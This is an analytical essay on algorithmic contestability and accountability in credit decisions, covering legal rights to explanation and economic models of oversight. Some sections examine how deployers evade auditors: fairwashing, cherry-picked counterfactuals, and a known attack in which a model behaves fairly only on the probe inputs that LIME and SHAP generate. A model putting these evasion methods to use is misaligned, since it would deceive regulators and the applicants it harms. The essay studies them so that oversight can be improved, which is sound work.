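### Contesting a refusal or changing the file

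*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestation from recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and looks for a change, such as paying off other debts, that would make them more likely both to repay and to get the loan. One who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence to persuade the lender to reverse its decision. Researchers have studied recourse far more than contestation, which Freiesleben and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of clear formal definitions of contestability, though they add that lenders have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions.

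In Hullman and colleagues' version of recourse, the state s is the gap between the desired prediction and the one an altered file would receive. The applicant sees the current file, its prediction and a feature attribution, then chooses the altered file. The payoff is −s², which is 0 if the altered file would receive exactly the desired prediction and negative otherwise.

This payoff only roughly matches what applicants want. If an applicant needs a score of 0.60, altered files that would score 0.50 and 0.70 both earn −0.01, although only the second would get the loan. The payoff also ignores effort, so doubling one's income counts the same as closing an unused account. Hullman and colleagues mention an alternative in which the lender lists several changes that would work and the applicant decides whether to make the effort.

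Even with a better payoff, this problem would not model contestation, because nothing in it depends on whether the refusal was right. Suppose the lender approves applicants who earn at least 30,000 a year, and a clerk has entered one applicant's income as 23,000 instead of 32,000. The recourse advice would be to earn 7,000 more, even though the applicant's actual income already meets the threshold.

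### The value of seeing the record

Contestation needs its own decision problem. Suppose one refusal in ten rests on a wrong record, meaning that the lender would have approved the loan if it had had the right figures. Contesting costs the applicant 0.15 and a reversal is worth 1. The lender checks every challenge properly. The unknown state is whether the record is wrong, and the payoffs are:

| | Refusal rests on a wrong record | Record is right |
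|---|---|---|
| Contest | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Accept | 0 | 0 |

An applicant who learns only that the lender has refused the loan expects 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 from contesting. The applicant therefore accepts the refusal, and every wrong refusal stands. If the lender discloses the values it has on record, the applicant can compare them with the true values and contest only when they differ. The average payoff per refusal is then 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, which is also the information gain because the payoff without disclosure is zero.

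Now suppose the lender names income as the main reason for the refusal but doesn't give the recorded figure. An applicant who earns 32,000 and doesn't know the lender's threshold cannot tell whether 32,000 was too little or the lender has the wrong number. If the lender names income equally often whether the record is right or wrong, the chance of an error is still 10%. The applicant still accepts the refusal, so the stated reason, though true, has no value for that decision.

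The lender's reason would be worth something if it were a strong enough sign of error. The applicant should contest only if the chance of an error exceeds 15%. That chance starts at 10%, so the reason would have to be about 1.6 times as common among wrong refusals as among right ones. If the lender named income in every refusal that rested on a wrong record and in half of the others, a refusal that named income would have an 18% chance of being wrong. The reason would then be worth 0.0175 per refusal, about a fifth of the value of the recorded figures.

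A counterfactual explanation can do better. An applicant who earns 32,000 and learns that the lender would have approved an income of 30,000 knows that the lender's record of their income is wrong. If income is the only figure the lender might have wrong, this explanation is worth the full 0.085. But a counterfactual about asking for a smaller loan would reveal nothing about the recorded income, and the applicant may not get to choose which counterfactual to receive.

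Disclosure can also reduce the number of challenges. If contesting cost only 0.05, even an applicant who hadn't seen the record would contest, with an expected payoff of 0.05. Seeing the record would raise that to 0.095, entirely because applicants with accurate records would no longer file pointless challenges.

The officer's benchmark includes none of these gains, because it is calculated from the file as recorded, so a refusal caused by a clerk's mistake counts as bad luck. An applicant who corrects the record adds information the officer never had, which can raise the lender's accuracy above the benchmark.

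### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define wrong decisions more generally, by the lender's own aims. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the lender cares about, so that people who would repay get loans and people who would default do not. Because the lender cannot know this fact in advance, it approves applicants whose probability of repayment exceeds some threshold, τ. A decision is epistemically correct if it is the one that the applicant's true features and the true probability call for. In symbols, where 1 means approval and 0 refusal:

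- Normatively correct decision: d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise.
- Epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if P(y = 1 | x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
- Actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where x̃ is the recorded file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

The actual decision can depart from the epistemically correct one because the record is wrong, because the model's estimate is wrong, or both.

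The two standards give different results for the lender whose income mark is right 85% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, refusing everyone with a bad mark is epistemically correct. But 15% of those applicants would have repaid, so their refusals are normatively incorrect.

Both standards take the lender's aims for granted. An applicant might object that the threshold is too strict, or that the model relies on a characteristic that no lender should use. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but set these objections aside. They think holding lenders to their own principles has a practical advantage, because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

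They then rank four claims that an applicant might establish, from the strongest grounds for a reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What the applicant establishes | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Overruling evidence that the lender neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features warranted approval | Wrong feature values, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
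| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision on some similar file | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimated probability is wrong for some similar file | LIME scores that conflict with a correct intuition |

Each of the lower three levels implies those below it. The top level is different because a refusal can be normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, like the refusals of the 15% who would have repaid.

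### What explanations can establish

Earlier writers were more hopeful about explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly as a way to give people grounds for contesting decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues object that this proposal did not specify when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. They credit Selbst and Barocas (2018) with the most detailed account, in which people combine an explanation with their own intuitions. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. An applicant who finds this absurd may have spotted a fault in the model.

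Freiesleben and colleagues analyze three combinations of this kind. They prove that a conflict between explanation and intuition can reveal an error on some file close to the applicant's. Their counterexamples show that the error need not be in the applicant's own case, even if the intuition is correct.

The simplest combination is a counterfactual and the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who earns 29,900 but would approve the same applicant at 30,000. If both cases warrant the same decision, one of the model's decisions is wrong. But the mistake may be the approval at 30,000, in which case the refusal was right.

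LIME can conflict with the intuition that a feature should always push the decision in one direction, such as that a higher income should never hurt. If LIME gives income a negative weight near the applicant's file, the model must have some probabilities wrong nearby, provided that LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough (its mean squared error must be smaller than the variance of the income term). But the wrong probabilities may not affect any decision. A model that lowers its estimate from 0.32 to 0.30 as income rises is mistaken, but with a threshold of 0.5 it may still be right to refuse applicants at both income levels.

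Anchors, a method that LIME's inventors published in 2018, finds conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision on similar files. It might show that the model refuses nearly everyone with a short employment history. An applicant may believe that a high salary is reason enough to approve a loan. If the share of similar files that combine a high salary with a short history is larger than the anchor's failure rate, the model must be refusing some of them, and those refusals are errors if the applicant's rule is correct. However, if a high salary was sufficient in the applicant's own case, the refusal was wrong whatever the anchor showed. The applicant would still have to prove that it was sufficient, and the anchor doesn't help with that.

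The intuitions are often wrong. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently. Very high incomes may come from volatile self-employment, and large debts can outweigh a high salary.

These results concern evidence strong enough that the lender should reverse its decision. An applicant deciding whether to contest needs much less evidence. In the worked example, a suspicious-looking explanation makes a challenge worthwhile if it is about 1.6 times as common among wrong refusals as among right ones. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that such conflicts reveal much, because most models make errors somewhere. Their theorems don't settle how much more often the conflicts accompany wrong refusals, which is an empirical question. Selbst and Barocas could therefore be right that explanations help people find decisions worth challenging, even if explanations are seldom enough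 to win the challenge.

The theorems also don't cover a rejected loan applicant who earns 32,000 and learns from a counterfactual explanation that 30,000 would have been enough. The applicant can compare that figure with their own income without any intuition about how lending ought to work, and the comparison can expose an error in the decision.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. The worked example used one of them, evidence of wrong feature values. A record may list a job that the applicant has since left, count the same debt twice, or include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the true values, and the model would have approved the application with those values, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. This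 conclusion assumes that the model is correct, but a lender that denied this would be questioning its own basis for deciding.

Some errors in a record don't affect the decision, so Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative files. Suppose another 20% of refusals involve a harmless error, in addition to the 10% that rest on a wrong record. An applicant who sees a mistake in the record now has a one in three chance of a reversal. Contesting is still worthwhile, but the average payoff falls to 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.055. An applicant who can test the corrected file would contest only when the correction changes the decision, which restores the payoff to 0.085 and saves the lender from reviewing harmless errors.

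Conflicting predictions from equally good models are the second kind of evidence. Training a model involves many choices, some as arbitrary as a random seed, and different choices would have produced other models that perform about as well. Suppose 30% of these models would approve an applicant and 70% would refuse. If approval is correct, 70% of the models are wrong about this person, and otherwise 30% are, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound assuming that the record is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

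The bound applies to the lender's way of choosing a model, but a refused applicant needs to know how likely it is that their own refusal was wrong. The bound is 30% whether 30% or 70% of the models would approve the applicant, although the applicant clearly has a stronger case if 70% would. To estimate the chance that the refusal was wrong, the applicant would also need to know how often the majority of the models is right.

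Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model never considered. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a school accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the school knew, but it no longer is. They support such challenges with the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence, and with a theorem that extra evidence cannot increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if the decision-maker uses it perfectly.

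That theorem holds for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a default costs the lender 3 and a repaid loan earns 1, so the lender approves only applicants with more than a 75% chance of repaying. It approves a group whose chance is 80%, so 20% of its decisions about them are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into equal halves with chances of 95% and 65%. The lender now refuses the second half, and its share of wrong decisions rises to 35%, because most of the people it refuses would have repaid. Its average payoff still doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40. Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that extra evidence cannot reduce an ideal decision-maker's payoff, not that fewer people will be wrongly refused.

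Applicants would normally submit only evidence that helps them, so this problem is more likely when the lender gathers the evidence. The lender's model cannot process a fact it was not built to use, so the applicant has to negotiate with the lender and argue that the new fact raises the probability of repayment enough to reverse the refusal. No evidence can correct some wrong refusals, such as when an applicant looks certain to default but will win the lottery.

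### What people can obtain by law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorizes them or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

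The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided the agency had done enough.

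The judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organization actually applied to their data. The explanation's main purpose in such cases is to let them express their views and contest the decision. It must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the organization claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

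Under the judgment, the right to check the accuracy of one's data and the right to an explanation fall under different parts of Article 15. The distinction matters in the worked example because the copy of the data is worth 0.085, while an explanation that only names income is worth nothing.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR could support broader rights. On their reading, the right to express a point of view includes submitting new evidence, and the right to an explanation could include running the model on other files or learning how much equally good models disagree. These are proposed interpretations of the law, and the 2025 judgment does not require either form of access. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would be costly and might expose proprietary information, but argue that without such evidence the right to contest could become meaningless.

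The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, announced the member states' negotiating position on simplifying data protection rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the proposal was then heading into negotiations between the EU's institutions, so it had not yet changed anyone's rights.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements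 of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, notes that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

When this right takes effect is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Those systems include ones that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The amendment did not postpone Article 86. Read literally, the Act therefore already grants the right, but only for decisions based on high-risk systems,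 and the rules that make a credit-scoring system high-risk don't yet apply. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would be raising an unsettled legal question. Even after that date, many existing systems may remain outside the Act, which will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design then changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

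In the United States, refused credit applicants receive an adverse-action notice. As Hullman and colleagues mention, the lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes this duty, but a reason such as "income" without a figure is the kind of disclosure that had no value in the worked example. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. The report brings applicants closer to seeing the recorded values, although it would not reveal a mistake in the lender's own files.

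### Measuring whether people contest the right decisions

Much of the research on people who receive algorithmic decisions is about how fair the process seems to them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study that found that being able to contest a decision contributed to people's sense that the procedure was fair, but found no evidence that human oversight did. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) criticizes most studies in this area for examining explanations separately from the right to contest. Yurrita argues that people who want to contest a decision also need to know why the organization built the system and chose to use it.

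*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyzed responses from individuals and organizations to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, the first to make contestability a core principle. The respondents saw contestability as a way to protect individuals, and their descriptions resembled the ways people already challenge human decisions, but they did not fully agree on what it means.

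Fairness ratings don't measure whether an explanation helps people contest wrong decisions. A reassuring explanation could raise those ratings and also discourage an applicant whose record is wrong. To detect this, researchers would need to know which refusals are wrong, which they can rarely tell from real lending data. They could instead give participants the documents of a fictional applicant, plant an error in some of the lender's records and tell participants that the lender has refused the loan. Different groups would receive no explanation, the main reason, a counterfactual or the recorded values. Some of those who saw the recorded values could also test corrected files.

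The study should then measure h, the share of wrong refusals that people contest, and f, the share of right refusals that they contest. With the payoffs in the worked example, the average payoff per refusal is

0.10 × 0.85 h − 0.90 × 0.15 f = 0.085 h − 0.135 f

If people who saw the recorded values contested 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, they would average 0.0375. An ideal applicant would average 0.085, so the difference of 0.0475 would be behavioral loss. People who didn't contest a wrong refusal might have overlooked the planted error, or seen it and decided a challenge wasn't worth the trouble.

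Planting errors in half of the records would produce more data on wrong refusals, but participants might notice and start contesting everything. Keeping the rate at one in ten and showing each person ten refusals would avoid this, and 400 participants would still see 400 wrong refusals in total. Some of the other records should contain harmless errors, to test whether people can tell which errors matter.

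The study should also follow each challenge to its outcome. If the lender's reviewers reversed only half of the wrong refusals that people contested, the recorded values would be worth 0.035 instead of 0.085. Reviewers may be more willing to reverse a decision when the applicant can point to a specific wrong figure, so the type of explanation could affect how many challenges succeed as well as how many are made. Reviewers may also reverse some refusals that were right. A study that counted only the wrong decisions reversed would favor whichever explanation led to the most challenges. People who contested every refusal would get all the wrong ones reversed but would still lose an average of 0.05 per refusal.

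## Holding the deployer to account

A successful challenge corrects one decision. Regulators, courts and employers often also want the deployer to make fewer wrong decisions by checking its records, testing its model and replacing the model when conditions change. They can seldom watch the deployer do this work. They mostly see outcomes, such as defaults and complaints, which depend partly on luck. Economists call this moral hazard. The agent, here the deployer, chooses how much care to take, and the principal, here whoever oversees the deployer, wants that care taken but cannot observe it.

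Explanations can help an overseer by changing what the deployer does beforehand. A lender that expects a regulator to see how its model uses each feature may build a better model. Suppose careless record-keeping would reduce the accuracy of the lender's income mark from 85% to 75%. If the prospect of inspection prevents this, the rational benchmark for each loan is 0.85 instead of 0.75, but the explanation adds nothing to the officer's decision on any one application. The zero-value result of Hullman and colleagues does not cover this benefit because it assumes a fixed joint distribution of signals and states, which accountability changes.

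### When a signal improves an incentive scheme

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a principal should tie pay or penalties to some signal besides the outcome. The answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it reveals something about the agent's conduct that the outcome does not. If x is the outcome, y the signal and e the agent's conduct, the signal is worthless when

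p(x, y | e) = p(x | e) · p(y | x)

The last term does not contain e, so anyone who knew the outcome could produce the signal without knowing more about the agent's conduct. The signal is then a garbling of the outcome, where the unknown state is the agent's conduct.

Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thieves take, the insurer learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss, so it should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest. The extra signal does matter in an example from the 1979 paper, where a machine breaks down and an inspection shows whether the failed part was one the repairman looked after. The best contract pays him more if the part was not one he looked after.

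An explanation can serve the same purpose as that inspection. A lender's losses may rise because of a recession or because its model relies on an outdated postcode mark, and an accurate attribution could help a regulator tell which is the cause.

In Holmström's model, even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative and free. But the model assumes the agent dislikes risk. If the agent is indifferent to risk and penalties can be as large as necessary, the principal can get the right conduct by judging outcomes alone.

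### A fine for carelessness

Suppose a lender saves 2 by being careless, and the law caps the fine at 10. The regulator fines any lender that the evidence flags as careless. Outcomes alone flag 10% of careless lenders and 5% of careful ones. Honest explanations raise the share of careless lenders flagged to 40%, but that share is only 15% if careless lenders can doctor their explanations.

| Evidence | Careless lenders flagged | Careful lenders flagged | Extra expected fine for carelessness | Does it deter? |
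|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | No |
| Outcomes and honest explanations | 40% | 5% | 3.5 | Yes |
| Outcomes and doctored explanations | 15% | 5% | 1.0 | No |

The fine deters carelessness only if being careless raises a lender's expected fine by more than 2, so the regulator has to flag more than 25% of careless lenders. Without the cap, the regulator could deter them by judging outcomes alone and setting a fine above 40, but careful lenders would then pay more than 2 on average for bad luck. With honest explanations, a fine just above 5.7 is enough, and careful lenders pay about 0.29 on average.

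The regulator could save money by demanding explanations from only some lenders. Holmström's paper mentions two ways to do this, checking at random and checking only after a bad outcome. Random checks work in this example if they cover more than half of the lenders. Checking only after a bad outcome does not work, because the explanation has to expose careless lenders whose outcomes look normal. Even if explanations cleared every careful lender and no careless one, the regulator would flag only 10% of careless lenders and no careful ones, so carelessness would add just 1 to a lender's expected fine.

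The cap on the penalty causes this failure. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove that an informative signal can be worthless when the law or the agent's wealth limits the penalty. If a bad outcome already brings the maximum penalty, further evidence of carelessness cannot increase it.

If the scheme with honest explanations works, every lender is careful, so every fine falls on a careful lender that was unlucky. In his lecture, Holmström points out the same oddity in the general model, where the principal already knows that the agent will take care, so there is "nothing to infer" when the evidence arrives. The regulator learns nothing about the lenders' care from the explanations, but without them the lenders would be careless. If the regulator noticed this and began to waive the fines, it would soon lose the deterrent. The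 explanations are therefore valuable only if the regulator commits to a rule in advance and lenders believe that it will follow the rule.

This value is still a gain in expected payoff. If a careless lender costs its applicants 5 and saves itself 2, then preventing the carelessness is worth 3 per lender, less the cost of running the scheme. (The fines themselves only move money from lenders to the state.)

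### Choosing what the regulator sees

The example treats an explanation as a flag that is either raised or not. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, model what the explanation should contain. Their regulator and lender want somewhat different things from a credit model, and the model is too complex for the regulator to examine in full. The regulator instead sees a summary, which consists of the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen features. It sets the values that these coefficients must take, and the lender chooses the rest of the model. The result is

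final model = (regulator's coefficients × chosen features) + (the part of the lender's preferred model that those features do not explain)

The regulator's influence therefore depends on which features the summary covers. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether their résumé has gaps. The company wants men's and women's scores to differ less. If the summary covers only degrees, the company controls how much a degree counts, but the manager can still penalize gaps, which may be more common among women. A summary that covers gaps would serve the company better, even if degrees account for more of the variation in scores.

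They prove more generally that when a regulator and a lender want different predictions for the same applicants, the best summary covers the features that best explain the difference between their preferred models. Standard explanation tools are instead designed to describe the model's average behavior. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between two groups, the best features to include are those that best predict which group a person belongs to.

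The theory also addresses whether regulators should insist on simple models that they can understand completely. In the theory, a regulator does better by allowing a complex model and regulating its summary whenever the regulator's disagreement with the lender is easier to summarize than the regulator's own ideal model.

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables. The complex models used all 518, while the simple model and the summaries used five. The regulator wanted similar scores for minority and non-minority applicants, and the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

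| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple model set by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |
| Complex model, standard summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted summary nearly eliminated the gap in approvals, and the model remained more accurate than the simple one. But average scores still differed by 4 points, so a gap could reappear at another approval threshold or in interest rates that depend on the score. In a second test, where the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession, targeting barely reduced the recession error, from 0.1564 with the standard summary to 0.1555 with the targeted one.

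These results show what a regulator could achieve under favorable conditions. Blattner and colleagues calculated, rather than observed, how a lender would respond to each rule. Their regulator knows the distribution of the data and its own ideal model. Most importantly, the summary always describes the model accurately, whereas real deployers may write their own explanations.

### Explanations from a party with opposed interests

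*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, while a bank that has to explain a refusal wants one the applicant cannot use against it.

The bank also has many explanations to choose from. It can pick the method, its settings, the data against which the method compares the applicant and, to some extent, the model itself, since models that make the same predictions can have different attributions. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

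The lender's choice of comparison data can change which marks appear to explain a refusal. Suppose its model gives half a point for a good income mark and half a point for a good postcode mark, and an applicant has neither. If half of all applicants have each good mark, SHAP compares this applicant with everyone and assigns −0.25 to income and −0.25 to postcode. If the lender instead compares the applicant only with people who also have a bad postcode mark, half of whom have good incomes, the score for postcode becomes zero and income appears to be the only reason for the refusal. Both calculations are correct, but the second hides the model's use of postcode.

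*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the idea of fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists limiting liability among a deployer's possible motives, and notes that hiding discrimination also prevents people from contesting it. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), reports that a misleading explanation built for one set of people can also rationalize a model's later decisions about others. It concludes that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

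*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much access an auditor would need. It considers auditors who can only collect decisions and their explanations, as a group of refused applicants might. To check an explanation from a method such as LIME or Anchors, these auditors need other cases from the small region that the explanation describes. If one applicant in a million falls in that region, finding ten takes about ten million applications. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed can be impractically large, particularly when the model uses many features, and conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Their analysis does not cover SHAP.

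Even extensive access may not expose a selective explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the one that ranks highest under the provider's own rule. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender's rule is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, in which she is a man earning €28,000. To avoid mentioning gender, the lender claims that its rule is to report the counterfactual at the smallest overall distance from the applicant, in which she is 31 and earns €26,000 in a permanent job. The substitute rule is reasonable, and the reported counterfactual does rank first under it, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the one that changes gender.

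Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking often affected the usual quality measures less than ordinary variation among counterfactuals did. Cherry-picked explanations could therefore be statistically indistinguishable from others, even to an auditor with full access to the procedure.

Detecting false explanations looks more promising. In one well-known attack, a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations do not reveal the discrimination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated this attack and proposes a measure that always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This result, however, concerns a known attack and explanations that name the wrong feature. The cherry-picking lender gives a true counterfactual, so an accuracy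 test would not catch the cherry-picking.

A regulator can also reduce the deployer's freedom to choose explanations. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures and reproducible explanations rather than looking for manipulation afterwards. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the deployer's explanations and test the model directly. This advice is compatible with Blattner and colleagues' results, in which the regulator chooses the summary. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests might resemble explanation methods, but think what matters is that the examiner designs and runs them.

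A regulator may be able to deter manipulation without catching much of it. In the fine example, suppose the regulator detects doctoring with probability q, never accuses an honest lender, and imposes the same fine of 10. A careless lender that doctors its explanation then faces an extra expected fine of 1 + 8.5q, which exceeds 2 if q is above about 12%. A regulator that tries to reproduce one explanation in eight could reach that rate if every doctored explanation failed to reproduce, but not if the lender can change its rule after seeing the results.

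### When more information does harm

An ideal agent acting alone is never worse off for seeing a signal, but this guarantee no longer holds when other people also see the signal and change what they do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two people each own a house worth 100, and one of the houses will burn down. If neither knows which, they can agree to share the loss, and each ends up with 50. If a forecast reveals which house will burn before they agree, the owner of the safe house will refuse to share and will keep 100, while the other is left with nothing. If each values wealth by its square root, the forecast lowers their average payoff from 7.1 to 5. Ignoring the forecast would not help either owner, because the other would still act on it.

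A regulator keeps some of the lone agent's protection if it can commit to a rule of disregarding a signal, but it cannot do so credibly under public pressure to act on every alarming explanation.

Explanations can also do harm by helping applicants game the model. Suppose applicants learn that the lender looks only at the income mark, and 40% of those with a bad mark get a good one without becoming any more likely to repay. The share of applicants with good marks rises from 50% to 70%, but only 65% of them would repay, compared with 85% before. The lender's rational benchmark falls from 0.85 to 0.71. If everyone with a bad mark did this, the benchmark would fall to 0.50 and the file would no longer help the lender decide.

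This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the theorem compares signals about a fixed state, and the disclosure has changed how the file relates to repayment. Disclosure can also lead applicants to become more likely to repay. If the same 40% paid off debts or found steadier work, and became as likely to repay as others with good marks, the lender would remain right 85% of the time and could safely make more loans. Computer scientists in a field called strategic classification study how to design rules that discourage applicants from improving their files without becoming more likely to repay.

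Holmström encountered both sides of this problem as a planner at a Finnish conglomerate, before becoming an economist. He collected data for a large model that would advise headquarters on which factories should receive investment. Factory managers asked what numbers to enter to get the money they wanted, and Holmström came to distrust the data and suggested abandoning the project. Smaller models that helped each factory with its own planning had some success. Explaining why these models proposed a solution was the key step, because it helped reveal what they had left out. Managers had reason to correct these models because they used them for their own planning, whereas entering misleading data in the large model could bring their factories more money.

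One response is to give detailed explanations to the regulator but not the public. Blattner and colleagues assume such confidential audits, so their results do not depend on how applicants would react. But confidentiality conflicts with giving refused applicants the information they need to contest a decision. Giving applicants a copy of their own recorded data should carry less risk of gaming than describing the model, because the data doesn't reveal how much each figure counts.

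Deployers can game a rule as well. If fines depend on explanations, a lender may put its effort into a model that is easy to defend instead of one that decides well. Holmström warns that strong financial incentives often have this kind of effect, and cites the Wells Fargo scandal, in which some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

### The professional who answers for the decision

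The person who uses the model is also held accountable. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post gave the example of a radiologist who can choose whether to use an AI tool. If something goes wrong, the radiologist will find it hard to defend the decision by citing the tool's accuracy in testing, so it can be rational to avoid a black box that is more accurate than the average expert. An explanation that lets the radiologist meaningfully review the tool's output could make the tool acceptable, even if decisions are somewhat worse than with the black box.

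Suppose a correct reading is worth 1 to the radiologist. Because of blame, a mistake is worth −0.5 if the radiologist used their own judgment or reviewed the tool's reasons, and −2 if they simply followed a black box.

| | Accuracy | Radiologist's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 72% | 0.58 |
| Black box | 85% | 0.55 |
| Less accurate tool with reviewable reasons | 80% | 0.70 |

A hospital that compared the two tools on accuracy alone would buy the black box, and the radiologist would not use it. Patients' readings would be 72% accurate instead of 80%. The explanation is valuable because it gets the radiologist to use the tool, whether or not it improves any reading.

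This argument assumes that explanations reduce blame, which the reader inferred and did not present as a finding about courts. Another reader replied that responsibility is hard to assign anyway. If a loan officer refuses a loan that a model gives a 65% chance of default, a mistake might come from the training data, the algorithm's tuning or how the system displayed its uncertainty. Researchers could test the assumption by showing mock jurors the same medical error with and without an explanation on the doctor's screen and asking how much the doctor should pay in damages.

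The effect could also be the opposite. If the screen showed that a refusal rested entirely on the applicant's postcode, an officer who approved the refusal would find it harder to plead ignorance. The informativeness principle implies that a court should want that explanation on record, because it can provide evidence of how careful the officer was that the outcome does not. The officer might therefore prefer a tool without explanations, while the lender might prefer one with them because it could then argue that the officer should have noticed the problem.

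That defense would often be unfair to the officer. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm a biased model did to clinicians' accuracy. An explanation on the screen is therefore weak evidence that a careful professional would have caught the fault. But if courts excused professionals whenever they were shown an explanation, professionals would have less reason to read it. A record of which recommendations the professional questioned or overruled, and why, would be better evidence of care than the presence of an explanation.

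## Reasons owed to people whatever they do next

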